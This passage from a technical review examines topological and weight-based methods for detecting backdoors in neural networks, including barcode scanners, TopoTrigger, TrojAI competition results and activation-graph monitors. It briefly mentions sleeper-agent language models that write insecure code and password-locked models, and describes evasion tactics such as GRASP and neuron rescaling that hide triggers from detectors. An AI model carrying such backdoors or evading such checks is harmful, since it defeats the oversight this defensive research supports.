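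The team repeated the comparison of clean and backdoored networks with these altered images and still found significant differences in the barcodes. This result is more useful than that of the first test because none of the inputs contained the real trigger. It suggests that backdoor training changes how neurons vary together even on nearly normal images.

The paper does not establish why this works. A network trained to react to a small mark may become more sensitive to small local changes in general. If so, the method should work best for triggers that are small and local. There is less reason to expect it to work for a colour filter over the whole image or a natural feature such as a pair of glasses.

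### How well it detected backdoors

Zheng and colleagues trained four sets of 120 or 140 networks, half of them backdoored. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each backdoored network, the attack altered 20% of the training images with a trigger shaped like a reversed letter lambda in a random corner. The trigger made the network mistake one chosen class for another. The clean and backdoored networks had the same average accuracy on ordinary images, about 99% on MNIST and 84% on CIFAR-10, so the scanner could not have told them apart by accuracy.

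Another set, with 54 clean and 57 backdoored networks, covered a stealthier "label-consistent" attack, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. The team also used public models from Round 1 of the TrojAI competition, which classify artificial traffic signs.

The paper compares the scanner with three published detectors and with a baseline that uses the correlations without topology. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that changes the model's outputs. Universal Litmus Patterns learns test images for which clean and backdoored models give different outputs. DFTND compares a model's internal responses to an image before and after an adversarial change to the image.

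| Models | Topological AUC | Raw-correlation AUC | Best published rival's AUC | Topological accuracy | Best published rival's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent attack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
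| TrojAI Round 1, ResNet | 0.87 | Not reported | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI Round 1, DenseNet | 0.69 | Not reported | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

On the team's own models with ordinary poisoning, the topological scanner had the highest AUC every time, usually by a wide margin. But each test used only 24 or 28 networks, the 20% held out from training, so one mistake changed the accuracy by about four percentage points. Repeating each experiment five times helps, but the networks all came from the same pool, with the same trigger shape and the same rate of poisoning, so a high score shows that the scanner can recognise more examples of an attack it has already learned.

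The comparison with raw correlations is meant to show that topology captures something a correlation matrix does not reveal directly. The barcode is calculated from that same matrix, and the baseline kept only eight numbers from it: the five largest singular values, which summarise its dominant patterns, and three measures of overall size after thresholding. A more demanding test would also include the average distance from each neuron to its nearest neighbour, which is closely related to the mean death of the 0-bars, or the average correlation between shallow and deep layers, which measures the proposed shortcut without using topology.

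On the label-consistent attack, the raw-correlation baseline also reached an AUC of 1.00, with an accuracy of 0.96 against 1.00 for the topological scanner. This attack was the easiest for both methods to detect, although it was designed to be harder to notice. Backdoor training apparently changed the correlations in this set so obviously that detection hardly required loops and spanning trees.

The TrojAI models are a better test because their triggers were randomly generated polygons and the share of altered training images ranged from 5% to 50%. The scanner's AUC was 0.87 on ResNets and 0.69 on DenseNets. Its accuracy on DenseNets was 0.62, compared with 0.63 for Universal Litmus Patterns. The weaker DenseNet results may be partly due to the architecture, which connects earlier layers directly to later ones, so even a clean model could have strong correlations between distant layers. The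 images, triggers and poisoning rates also differ from those in the team's own experiments, and the results do not separate these possible causes. The paper gives no results for InceptionV3, the third architecture in Round 1.

Zheng and colleagues also did not get the best performance out of the competing methods on these models. To save time, they ran Neural Cleanse with its default settings, chose the DFTND threshold from 200 randomly selected models, and trained Universal Litmus Patterns on random batches of 500. The code page of Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, a team in the competition, lists a July 2020 entry for Round 1 with an AUC of 0.91 on the competition's test models and 0.92 on a further held-out set. Zheng and colleagues used different models, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they make it doubtful that the topological scanner was the best available.

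The scanner also has to be trained on many networks labelled as clean or backdoored. In the team's own experiments, it learned from roughly 90 to 110 networks per set, and the team had planted backdoors in about half of them. The scanner can examine a model without being given its trigger, but the training networks must include backdoors that resemble the one in that model. Someone who receives a single suspicious model would therefore have to train a similar collection of networks and guess what kind of backdoor to plant in them.

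### What the theorems prove

The paper supports its experiments with two theorems. One states that a backdoor can change a barcode, and the other that a barcode computed from enough inputs is accurate.

**The existence theorem** states that there are two small networks, one performing well on clean data and the other on poisoned data, whose 1-bars differ by a bottleneck distance of at least 0.9. Zheng and colleagues prove it by constructing the networks by hand. The inputs form four clusters at the corners of a square. Ordinary inputs are in the bottom two, and the trigger moves an input to the top. Both networks separate left from right, but the backdoored one reverses its answers at the top. Each network has eight hidden neurons that output 0 or 1.

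In the clean network, each neuron detects either the left half or the right half. The eight neurons form two groups of identical neurons, so there is no loop. In the backdoored network, four neurons detect the left, right, top and bottom halves, and four detect the corners. Each corner neuron has a correlation of 0.577 with each of the two neurons whose halves contain its corner. These links join all eight neurons into a ring at scale 0.423, and triangles fill the ring at scale 1.333.

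The resulting 1-bar has a length of 0.91, presumably the source of the 0.9 figure, but the bottleneck distance is about 0.46. The clean network has no 1-bar to match this one, so the best match is an imaginary zero-length bar at this bar's midpoint, which moves each end by half the bar's length. The two barcodes still differ, so the mistake affects the number but not the basic claim.

That claim is much weaker than what a scanner needs. A network can solve the clean task with the same eight neurons as the backdoored one, by assigning the two left corners to one answer and the two right corners to the other. This network ignores the trigger, but its barcode is identical to the backdoored network's because only the output connections differ. The loop in the proof therefore reflects how Zheng and colleagues chose to build the network, and finding it would not tell a defender whether the network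 had a backdoor. They themselves present the example only as a demonstration of feasibility.

**The convergence theorem** concerns the number of inputs. Suppose a defender examines N models with at most m neurons each, and wants every barcode to be within a bottleneck distance ε of the one that unlimited inputs would give. The theorem states that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of independent inputs per model is at least

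16R⁶(ln N + 2 ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (r⁴ε²).

Here R is an upper limit on the size of ψ, the function that compares two activations. The constant r is a lower limit on the average of ψ when it compares a neuron with itself. If ψ is the product of two activations, r is at most the smallest mean squared activation of any neuron.

For 100 models, 1,000 neurons, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the sum of logarithms is 4.61 + 13.82 + 3.00 = 21.42. With R = r = 1, the formula gives 16 × 21.42 / 0.01, or about 34,000 inputs per model. This requirement grows slowly with the number of models or neurons, because both appear inside logarithms. Ten times as many neurons would raise it only to about 42,000.

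The lower limit r matters far more, because it appears to the fourth power:

| Lower limit r (with R = 1) | Inputs required per model |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 34,000 |
| 0.5 | About 550,000 |
| 0.1 | About 340 million |
| 0.01 | About 3.4 trillion |

When R = 1, the most favourable case is r = 1. If ψ is the product of two activations, this case requires every neuron to output 1 or −1 on every input. A neuron that outputs 1 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the others has a mean squared activation of 0.01, which puts it in the last row. Neurons that respond to a rare pattern behave like this, and they are the ones a backdoor scanner most needs to measure. Leaving out neurons with low mean squared activation would improve the guarantee but could remove the evidence of a backdoor.

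The theorem's guarantee requires these numbers of inputs, but far fewer may be enough in practice. The formula is also a rough guide because multiplying every activation by the same constant changes R and r, and therefore the required number of inputs, without changing any correlation.

When the defender uses altered copies of a few clean images, the theorem applies at best to the barcode for that artificial collection of images. It does not show that this barcode resembles the one for ordinary or triggered inputs. Zheng and colleagues correctly conclude that with enough inputs, a gap between the measured barcodes probably reflects a real gap between the models. But the theorem does not establish the cause of that gap, which could be a backdoor or any other difference in how the models were trained.

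### Other causes of the same signal

Later work with the same correlation graph suggests that other training problems do change the barcode. *Be Persistent* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2024) studied shortcut learning, in which a network relies on easy but irrelevant features, such as grass when identifying cows. The paper argues that these shortcuts are connected to the other kind, links between distant layers, because an easy feature gives the network an unusually direct path from input to output.

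Their main experiment used "unlearnable" images, which someone has altered imperceptibly so that a network trained on them performs badly on normal images. People might do this to protect their photographs from companies that collect training data without permission. Dolatabadi and colleagues made unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10 with six methods, none of which plants a trigger that an attacker can use later. They trained 70 ResNet18 networks on each version and 70 on the original images. For all six methods, the average length of the 1-bars differed from that of the clean networks, with p-values close to zero.

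A second experiment compared ordinary face classifiers with ones trained to be less biased. The networks predicted attributes such as blonde hair, which is more common among the women than the men in the training photographs. The team trained 10 networks of each kind for each attribute and reports that the barcodes again distinguished the two kinds.

These results support the idea that bad training data can leave a topological trace, but they also make a positive result from a backdoor scanner harder to interpret. Networks trained on unlearnable data perform poorly on normal images, so an ordinary accuracy test would catch them. Biased networks are a more serious problem because they can be accurate overall and still rely on the wrong feature. Ballester and colleagues also report that the averages and spreads of the deaths of both kinds of bar correlate with a network's generalisation gap,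 the difference between its performance on training data and on new data. Zheng and colleagues matched their clean and backdoored networks on test accuracy but did not include clean networks with biases or other learned shortcuts, so it is unclear how often the scanner would flag an ordinary flaw as a backdoor.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) nevertheless still cites shortcuts as a tendency of backdoored image networks. Reese and colleagues repeat the claim in the TrojAI programme's final report and add that the method "can also be applied to other types of neural networks", but their account includes no new detection results. They consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach. In the 2021 talk, Chen listed two next steps that would have tested the claim further: studying the few networks with strong shortcuts, and moving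 on to language models and their attention.

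## Topology of weights and of reconstructed triggers

The correlation scanner of Zheng and colleagues has to run inputs through the suspect model. A scanner could instead compute a barcode from the weights alone, but there appears to be no published evidence that such barcodes detect backdoors. Persistent homology can help with trigger inversion, the search by optimisation for an input pattern that would set off a suspected backdoor. Adding a topological term to this search has brought a small improvement on image triggers.

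### Neural persistence

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, wanted to measure the structural complexity of a network. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the absolute value of every weight by the largest one in the network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1.
2. In each layer, start with unconnected neurons and a threshold of 1. Lower the threshold, adding each connection when the threshold reaches its weight.
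3. Record the 0-bars. A bar that ends when a connection of weight w merges two pieces has length 1 − w.
4. Combine the lengths into one number, usually √Σ(1 − w)², where the sum runs over the connections in the layer's maximum spanning tree.

Suppose two neurons feed two others through connections with scaled weights of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The tree keeps the three strongest connections, so the bars have lengths 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and the neural persistence is √0.29, or about 0.54. Rieck and colleagues then divide by the largest value possible for a layer of that size and average over the layers. The result is high when most connections in the tree are much weaker than the strongest one in the network.

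Neural persistence tends to rise during training, which makes it useful for deciding when to stop. Developers normally hold back some data for this purpose and stop when performance on it no longer improves. Rieck and colleagues instead stopped when neural persistence levelled off. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, this ended training half an epoch (half a pass through the data) earlier on average and lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. They also found that neural persistence distinguished well-trained networks from ones whose training they had sabotaged. However, a backdoored network is well trained for its normal task, so this finding does not suggest that the measure would identify one.

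Later work casts doubt on how much topology the measure captures. Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, shuffled the weights within each layer of trained networks. This keeps the values of the weights but destroys any pattern in how strong connections are distributed among neurons. Shuffling significantly changed the distribution of neural persistence in 60 of 72 tests on the first layer, but in none of 144 tests on later layers. Without such a pattern, neural persistence was roughly a measure of the variance of the weights. Variance also worked about as well as neural persistence for deciding when to stop training, with two more epochs on average and slightly higher accuracy.

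A trigger's signal might travel through a chain of strong connections from one layer to the next, which neural persistence would miss because it treats each layer separately. If backdoored networks behave like the ones Girrbach and colleagues tested, it would also miss most of the pattern of weights within the later layers. A backdoor might still change the variance of the weights, but a scanner can measure that without computing a barcode.

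Neither team tested neural persistence on backdoored networks. Reese and colleagues' chapter on weight analysis covers averages, norms, histograms and singular values, but none of its detectors uses persistent homology.

### Classifying the weights directly

Contestants in TrojAI did well by analysing weights without using topology. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treated each weight as a feature and trained a linear classifier on labelled models with the same architecture. A model can have hundreds of millions of weights, so they first chose the 25 blocks of weights that best separated clean from backdoored training models. They then kept the 1,000 individual weights from those blocks whose AUCs were furthest from 0.5. When all the models had started from the same pretrained network, they subtracted that network's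 weights, leaving only the changes made in later training.

It is not obvious why this works. In one TrojAI set of image classifiers, Huster and colleagues found that the average size of the weights distinguished backdoored models from clean ones no better than chance, although a model that reacts strongly to a small trigger might be expected to have larger weights. A classifier given the size of the weights in each block separately reached 64% accuracy, so the backdoors evidently changed the weights, but not simply by making them larger.

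Models trained from random starting weights have no common neuron order. Huster and colleagues solved this problem by sorting the weights in each block from smallest to largest. According to Reese and colleagues, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers from a 2022 competition and from 0.44 to 0.90 on road-sign classifiers. Sorting lowered the AUC when the models shared a pretrained network and their neurons were already aligned, with a drop from 1.00 to 0.80 on one such set of ResNets.

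Sorting the weights takes very little computation and gives a result that doesn't depend on how the neurons are numbered, which is one of the main attractions of a barcode. It also keeps every weight, whereas a spanning tree discards most of them. A sorted list doesn't record which neurons each weight connects, but Girrbach and colleagues found that this information hardly affected neural persistence in later layers, so a barcode would probably add little to the sorted weights there.

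Other summaries of the weights can also work. *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (Hossain and Oates, 2022) compresses each model's weights into a few statistical components and trains a classifier on them. They report an AUC of 0.91 on 50 held-out digit classifiers and 0.89 on 144 object detectors from TrojAI. The backdoored digit classifiers all had the same white-patch trigger and mistook 0 for 9, so the first result is weak evidence that the method detects unfamiliar triggers.

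Like the correlation scanner, all these weight classifiers need labelled models similar to the suspect one. They also give the defender only a score, with no trigger to inspect or test.

### A topological penalty on candidate triggers

In trigger inversion, the defender repeatedly adjusts a clean image to make the model change its answer. If a small patch is enough, it may be the attacker's trigger. But the search can also produce scattered tiny changes that fool the model even though nobody planted them, or a change to the object itself.

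Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, tried to avoid scattered solutions by favouring candidate triggers made of few connected pieces. Their method, TopoTrigger, alters a clean image x with the same formula that describes a planted mark, (1 − m)x + mθ, but has to find the mask m and the pattern θ. It lets each mask pixel take any value from 0 to 1 so that it can improve the mask gradually. The search minimises

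L = L_flip + λ₁L_div + λ₂L_topo + R(m).

- L_flip is the model's output for the original class. Lowering it pushes the image out of that class, so the defender need not know which class the attacker wanted.
- L_div is lower when the candidate differs from earlier ones. TopoTrigger looks for three candidates per image, in case the first is not the real trigger.
- L_topo penalises extra pieces in the mask.
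- R(m) penalises masks that are large or spread out.

Hu and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 10.

To compute L_topo, the method lowers a threshold from 1 to 0 and keeps the mask pixels whose values are above it. A new piece appears at each peak in the mask values and dies when it joins a piece with a higher peak. The penalty is the sum of (birth − death)² over all the 0-bars except the longest.

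Suppose a row of five mask pixels has the values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5. The peak at 0.6 joins the main peak when the threshold reaches 0.2, and the peak at 0.5 joins at 0.1. Both bars have length 0.4, so the penalty is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The optimiser can reduce it by lowering the two smaller peaks, which makes the stray pieces fade, or by raising the gaps between the peaks, which merges the pieces with the main patch.

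The correlation scanner uses topology to describe how the network's neurons act together, but this barcode describes only the shape of a possible trigger.

After the search, TopoTrigger describes each candidate trigger by its size, position, number of pieces and success in changing the model's answer. A small neural network trained on models labelled clean or backdoored then uses these features to classify the model.

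Hu and colleagues tested TopoTrigger on the public models from TrojAI's first four rounds, each with about 1,000 traffic-sign classifiers. Its AUC was 0.90, 0.87, 0.89 and 0.92, while the best of five competing methods reached 0.71, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.58. These gaps overstate the value of the new search because TopoTrigger could learn from hundreds of labelled models. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of its advantage. When they replaced the trained classifier with a simple outlier test, the AUC in Round 4 fell to 0.63, compared with 0.52 to 0.58 for the other methods.

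They also compared their results with those of K-Arm, a trigger-inversion method with no topological term. K-Arm saves time by concentrating on the classes for which the search is making the most progress. Its accuracy over the four rounds was 0.90, 0.89, 0.91 and 0.89, compared with 0.91, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91 for TopoTrigger. The test procedures differed slightly, but neither method shows a clear advantage.

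The best evidence for the topological term comes from removing it. Hu and colleagues did this on Round 4 and varied the number of labelled models available for training:

| Labelled models | AUC with all terms | AUC without L_topo | AUC without L_div |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
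| 800 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The topological term raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.06. At every training-set size, the full method matched or beat the version without the term trained on twice as many labelled models. This could help a defender, since labelled models are expensive to produce. The term also cut the steps needed to find a reasonable trigger from about 50 to 30. However, the improvement with 800 models is smaller than the variation between test splits, which had standard deviations of 0.06 with the term and 0.04 without it. Searching for several different triggers helped more than favouring connected ones.

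The penalty suits a sticker or a painted mark. It is a poor guide to other triggers:

- A colour filter changes the whole image. Hu and colleagues handle filters with a separate search that has no topological term, so their results for Rounds 2 and 3, which include filters, depend partly on a method without topology.
- Two stickers at opposite ends of a road sign form two pieces, so the penalty counts against the correct answer.
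- A natural feature such as a red car requires no added patch.
- A phrase in a prompt consists of discrete words, and the method adjusts continuous pixel values on a grid. Some language-model backdoors also need two phrases, one in the developer's instructions and one in the user's message.
- A context, such as the topic of a conversation, can be spread over the whole prompt.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

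TrojAI offered a stricter test than most papers do. Contestants trained their detectors on public models and submitted them as sealed programs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology then ran the programs on sequestered models, using machines with no outside connection. Reese and colleagues give these AUCs for some of the later rounds:

| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear weight classifier | Best other detector |
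|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | Not reported | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | Not reported | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | Not reported | Not reported |
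| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 19, language models (April 2024) | Not reported | Not reported | 1.00 |

These results include no topological detector. Reese and colleagues describe both TopoTrigger and the correlation scanner but give no sequestered score for either. Some of TopoTrigger's researchers were on a competing team, so parts of it may have run on the sequestered models inside a larger detector. TopoTrigger's published AUCs come from repeated splits of the public models in Rounds 1 to 4. Hu and colleagues also used such splits in a 500-round search for the classifier's settings, which could have inflated the scores somewhat. Comparing TopoTrigger's AUC of 0.92 in Round 4 with a later leaderboard score would be misleading because the models, tasks and test conditions differ.

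Weight analysis was much less effective in Round 13, which included a greater variety of architectures and training data than Round 10. The linear classifier's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.52. The leading method, ODSCAN, used trigger inversion and reached 0.93. It restricted candidate triggers to polygons, which is a stronger assumption about shape than TopoTrigger makes and doesn't require persistent homology.

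Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast but works best on smaller models. A large network has many weights it does not need for its main task, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes that are hard to tell from ordinary variation. In one comparison using the same data and type of trigger, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. The researchers caution that size may not be the only cause, because larger models also produce more features and so require more labelled examples.

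Methods also transferred poorly between domains. One team's classifier, which used histograms of weights and singular values, had an AUC of 0.98 on game-playing agents but 0.67 on malware detectors. A version that also examined how the weights influenced the model's response to suspected triggers reached 0.90 on image classifiers but 0.51 on object detectors. Adapting even a successful idea to a new domain took the teams considerable work, so a topological result on road signs may not carry over to language models.

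Trigger inversion remained more effective as the models grew. BAIT, which won the April 2024 round, searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. The backdoored models in that round had learned to produce a particular sentence when another sentence appeared in the prompt. Such training links the words of the output so strongly that a model given the first word tends to produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries each possible first token, follows the most likely continuations and flags the model if one of them is consistently probable across many ordinary prompts. It achieved an AUC of 1.00 on the sequestered models and averaged 0.98 in its developers' own tests on 125 language models.

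A second team reached 1.00 in the April 2024 round. Its method measures how much the beginning of a text raises the probability of its ending. A large increase suggests that the model has memorised the two together. Both teams' methods suit backdoors with a fixed output. There is no such output to find in a sleeper agent that writes different insecure code for each request, or in a password-locked model that gives a different answer to each question. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved security challenge, partly because attackers can use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers.

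Naturally occurring shortcuts, which the report calls natural trojans, are a particular problem for trigger inversion. ODSCAN reports finding unplanted patches that worked more than half the time on normally trained object detectors, while its reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. TopoTrigger's penalty cannot separate natural patches from planted ones, because both can be equally compact.

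Ex-Ray is a method meant to distinguish injected triggers from natural ones. It first finds the neurons whose activations account for the ordinary difference between two classes, then those that account for the effect of the candidate trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. For example, a patch that makes the model identify one person as another by replacing the nose may only be using a real difference between their faces. Reese and colleagues report that adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion method, by 25%.

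An attacker can also make inversion harder. Another TrojAI team developed GRASP, a training technique that changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, so that gradient-based searches tend to miss it. TopoTrigger relies on the same gradients, and its preference for connected patches would not make them lead to the trigger.

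## Scoring a single input by the connections it activates

Unlike a model scanner, a topological input monitor needs a new barcode for every input. It can compute one from the activation graph, which records how strongly the input activates each of the network's connections. Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, used activation graphs to detect adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Later researchers adapted the idea to OOD inputs. Neither they nor Gebhart and Schrater tested their scores on a backdoor, so the evidence comes from these two related problems.

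### Activation graphs and adversarial images

The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer is |wᵢⱼaᵢ|, the absolute value of its weight times neuron i's activation. Even a connection with a large weight therefore has zero strength when neuron i's activation is zero. The absolute value gives strong suppression the same importance as strong excitation, since both can change the network's output.

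Gebhart and Schrater built one graph of an entire small digit classifier. To keep the calculation manageable, they used only the strongest 1% of connections in each layer. They added these connections from strongest to weakest and kept the connected pieces whose bars were longer than a cut-off.

They tested several detectors on 450 unaltered digits and 450 adversarial ones, made by altering each of 50 images to steer the network towards each of the nine wrong answers. The best detector counted the connections in the surviving pieces, because adversarial images tended to have more of them. It caught 440 of the 450 adversarial images and wrongly flagged 18 unaltered ones. On a second set, altered more heavily so that the network was confident in its wrong answers, it caught all 450 and wrongly flagged 14. On the first set, lowering the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the number of missed images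 from 10 to 158, and a defender without adversarial examples would have had little basis for choosing between the two values.

Another of their detectors compared the neurons in the surviving pieces with those that usually survive for each digit, and raised an alarm if the best-matching digit differed from the network's answer. At its best setting on the first set, it missed 20 adversarial images but wrongly flagged 102 of the 450 unaltered ones.

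In *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) extended this second idea by training a classifier on the connections in the surviving pieces. The networks had misclassified all of the adversarial images, but the classifier recovered the original class of 70% to 83% of them, depending on the network and dataset. The alterations apparently left much of the original activation pattern in place and added connections that did not resemble those of the wrong class.

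Flagging an input whenever the recovered class differs from the network's answer would still produce many false alarms. On ordinary MNIST digits, one network was right 97.6% of the time and the classifier based on its graphs was right 89.3% of the time, so the two must disagree on at least 8% of normal images.

Gebhart and Schrater wrote in 2017 that they could not envision an attack that would significantly weaken their detectors, even one by someone who knew how the detectors worked. They did not test such an attack, and they cited earlier work showing that detectors of adversarial images often fail against informed attackers.

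### Topological uncertainty

Lacombe and colleagues, in *Topological Uncertainty*, turned activation graphs into a score for unfamiliar inputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the input through the network and build a separate activation graph for each pair of adjacent layers.
2. Find the maximum spanning tree of each graph and sort its connection strengths from largest to smallest. The sorted list serves as the persistence diagram.
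3. Note which class the network predicts. Compare each list with the average list for the training inputs that the network placed in that class.
4. Average the resulting distances over the layers.

Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 and weights of 0.9 and −0.5 to neurons C and D. Neuron B has an activation of 0.2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.3 to C and D. The four connections have strengths 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.06. The tree contains the first three, because the fourth would close a loop, so the diagram is (0.9, 0.5, 0.1).

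The distance between two lists of N strengths is

Dist(w, w′) = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (wᵢ − w′ᵢ)²].

If the average list for the predicted class is (0.8, 0.4, 0.3), the differences are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. Their squares add up to 0.06, which divided by the three entries gives 0.02, so the distance is √0.02, or about 0.14. If the network has one other pair of layers, with a distance of 0.06, the topological uncertainty of the input is the average of the two distances, about 0.10.

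Lacombe and colleagues first considered measuring the distance to the most similar training input in the predicted class. They used the class average instead because it requires much less storage. But an average can be a poor summary of a varied class. If a class contains two kinds of image with different diagrams, even images that closely resemble the training images lie some distance from the average.

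The user sets an alarm threshold from the scores of the training inputs, so the method needs no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. However, the training inputs also supply the averages, so new normal inputs may score somewhat higher, which would produce more false alarms than the threshold implies.

### What the sorted list leaves out

Sorting the strengths discards information about which neurons were active. Suppose neuron A has weights of 1 and −1 to outputs C and D, and neuron B has weights of −1 and 1. With activations of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, output C receives 0.8 and output D receives −0.8, so the network chooses C. Swapping the two activations makes the network choose D, but the diagram is (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) in both cases.

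Gebhart and Schrater had already warned that completely different parts of a network can produce similar diagrams, so they kept track of the neurons. Topological uncertainty recovers a little of this information by using a separate average for each predicted class. This does not help if the classes have similar diagrams, or if a trigger produces an ordinary answer through unusual neurons that are about as active as the usual ones.

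The list also contains information that a defender could get more easily. A silent neuron's outgoing connections all have strength 0, so it adds a zero to the list. Doubling every activation in a layer doubles every value in the list. The number of active neurons and their average activation would therefore be natural baselines, but Lacombe and colleagues compared their score only with the network's confidence.

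A malicious supplier could also manipulate the score by rescaling a harmless neuron. Rescaling can change this barcode, as it can one built from raw weights, without changing the network's answers. For example, multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 makes its incoming connections 100 times as strong. Ordinary variation in those connections could then dominate the score and hide a smaller change caused by a trigger.

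### Results on unfamiliar images and molecules

For their main image test, Lacombe and colleagues trained a small network from a TensorFlow tutorial on CIFAR-10, then gave it digits, clothing, house numbers, textures and random noise. Their baseline was confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class. Low confidence normally suggests an unfamiliar input. The last column below shows the results of treating high confidence as suspicious instead.

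| Unfamiliar inputs | Topological AUC | Topological false positive rate at 95% detection | Confidence AUC | Confidence AUC, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.947 | 25.4% | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.882 | 18.8% | 0.272 | 0.728 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.864 | 65.6% | 0.549 | 0.451 |
| Uniform noise | 0.802 | 59.1% | 0.318 | 0.682 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.658 | 83.6% | 0.276 | 0.724 |
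| Textures | 0.573 | 90.3% | 0.326 | 0.674 |

Topological uncertainty had a higher AUC than confidence on all six sets, but it would be impractical as a monitor on most of them. Catching 95% of the texture images would mean false alarms on 90% of normal images. Even with MNIST digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, a quarter of normal images would set off an alarm.

The confidence baseline was also unusually weak. An AUC below 0.5 means that the network was typically more confident on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones. Confidence still contained information, since reversing its sign would have made it beat topological uncertainty on both house numbers and textures. However, a user could not have known in advance to reverse it, because the usual sign worked better for digits and clothing.

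This matters even more for the paper's best results, which come from two collections of molecules, MUTAG and COX2. Each molecule is a graph with atoms as points and bonds as links. Lacombe and colleagues trained a network on each collection and tested it on the other collection and on randomly generated graphs. The topological AUC was at least 0.998 in all four tests, with no false positives at 95% detection. Confidence had AUCs of 0.017, 0.31, 0.014 and 0.011. Reversing the sign of the confidence score turns these into 0.983, 0.69, 0.986 and 0.989, so in three tests confidence separated the groups almost as well as topology did.

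These tests were probably easy for other reasons too. COX2 molecules have 41 atoms on average and MUTAG molecules have 18. The networks received 40 numbers per molecule, including 30 computed from the graph's links, and for molecules with fewer than 30 atoms some of those 30 were filled in with zeros. A typical MUTAG molecule therefore has about 12 of these zeros and a typical COX2 molecule has none, so counting them might have been enough to tell the collections apart. The random graphs were meant to have as many atoms and links as the real ones, but the formula in the paper gives only about half as many links. A random graph imitating an average MUTAG molecule would have 18 atoms and about 9 links, too few to connect all the atoms.

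Another result cannot be right as printed. For a digit classifier shown clothing images, the paper reports an AUC of 0.64 for confidence, with a false positive rate of 0% at 95% detection. A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs with no false positives must have an AUC of at least 0.95. The figures for topological uncertainty, 0.98 and 5%, are consistent with each other.

The score may be more useful for detecting gradual changes in a stream of data. Lacombe and colleagues flipped up to 500 of the 784 pixels in handwritten digits. As the classifier's accuracy fell, topological uncertainty rose, but its confidence stayed close to 1. When they blurred the digits instead, confidence also reflected the loss of accuracy. They suggest comparing the distribution of scores from one day to the next, which is effectively a batch test.

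### Two batch tests for unfamiliar data

*Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yeh and Yang, 2025) extends this approach and relies on batches from the start. It uses Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight has a range of plausible values instead of one fixed value. Yeh and Yang drew 30 versions of a network from these ranges and computed the diagrams of the same input in each version. Their "predictive topological uncertainty" is the variance of these diagrams across the versions, averaged over the layers. It does not compare the input with a class average.

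Yeh and Yang tested whether two groups of inputs came from the same source by measuring the distance between their two sets of scores. They then shuffled the inputs between the groups many times to see how often chance produced a distance at least as large. Each network had about 51,000 weights and classified house numbers, digits or clothing, all reduced to small grey images. They tested each network on these three collections and on CIFAR-10.

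All nine comparisons between different collections gave p-values of 0.026 or less, and seven gave 0.001. When both groups came from the training collection, the p-values were 0.976 for house numbers, 0.946 for digits and 0.053 for clothing, the last just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper's text describes the comparison between house numbers and CIFAR-10 as a failure, but its table gives a p-value of 0.026, which would count as a detection.

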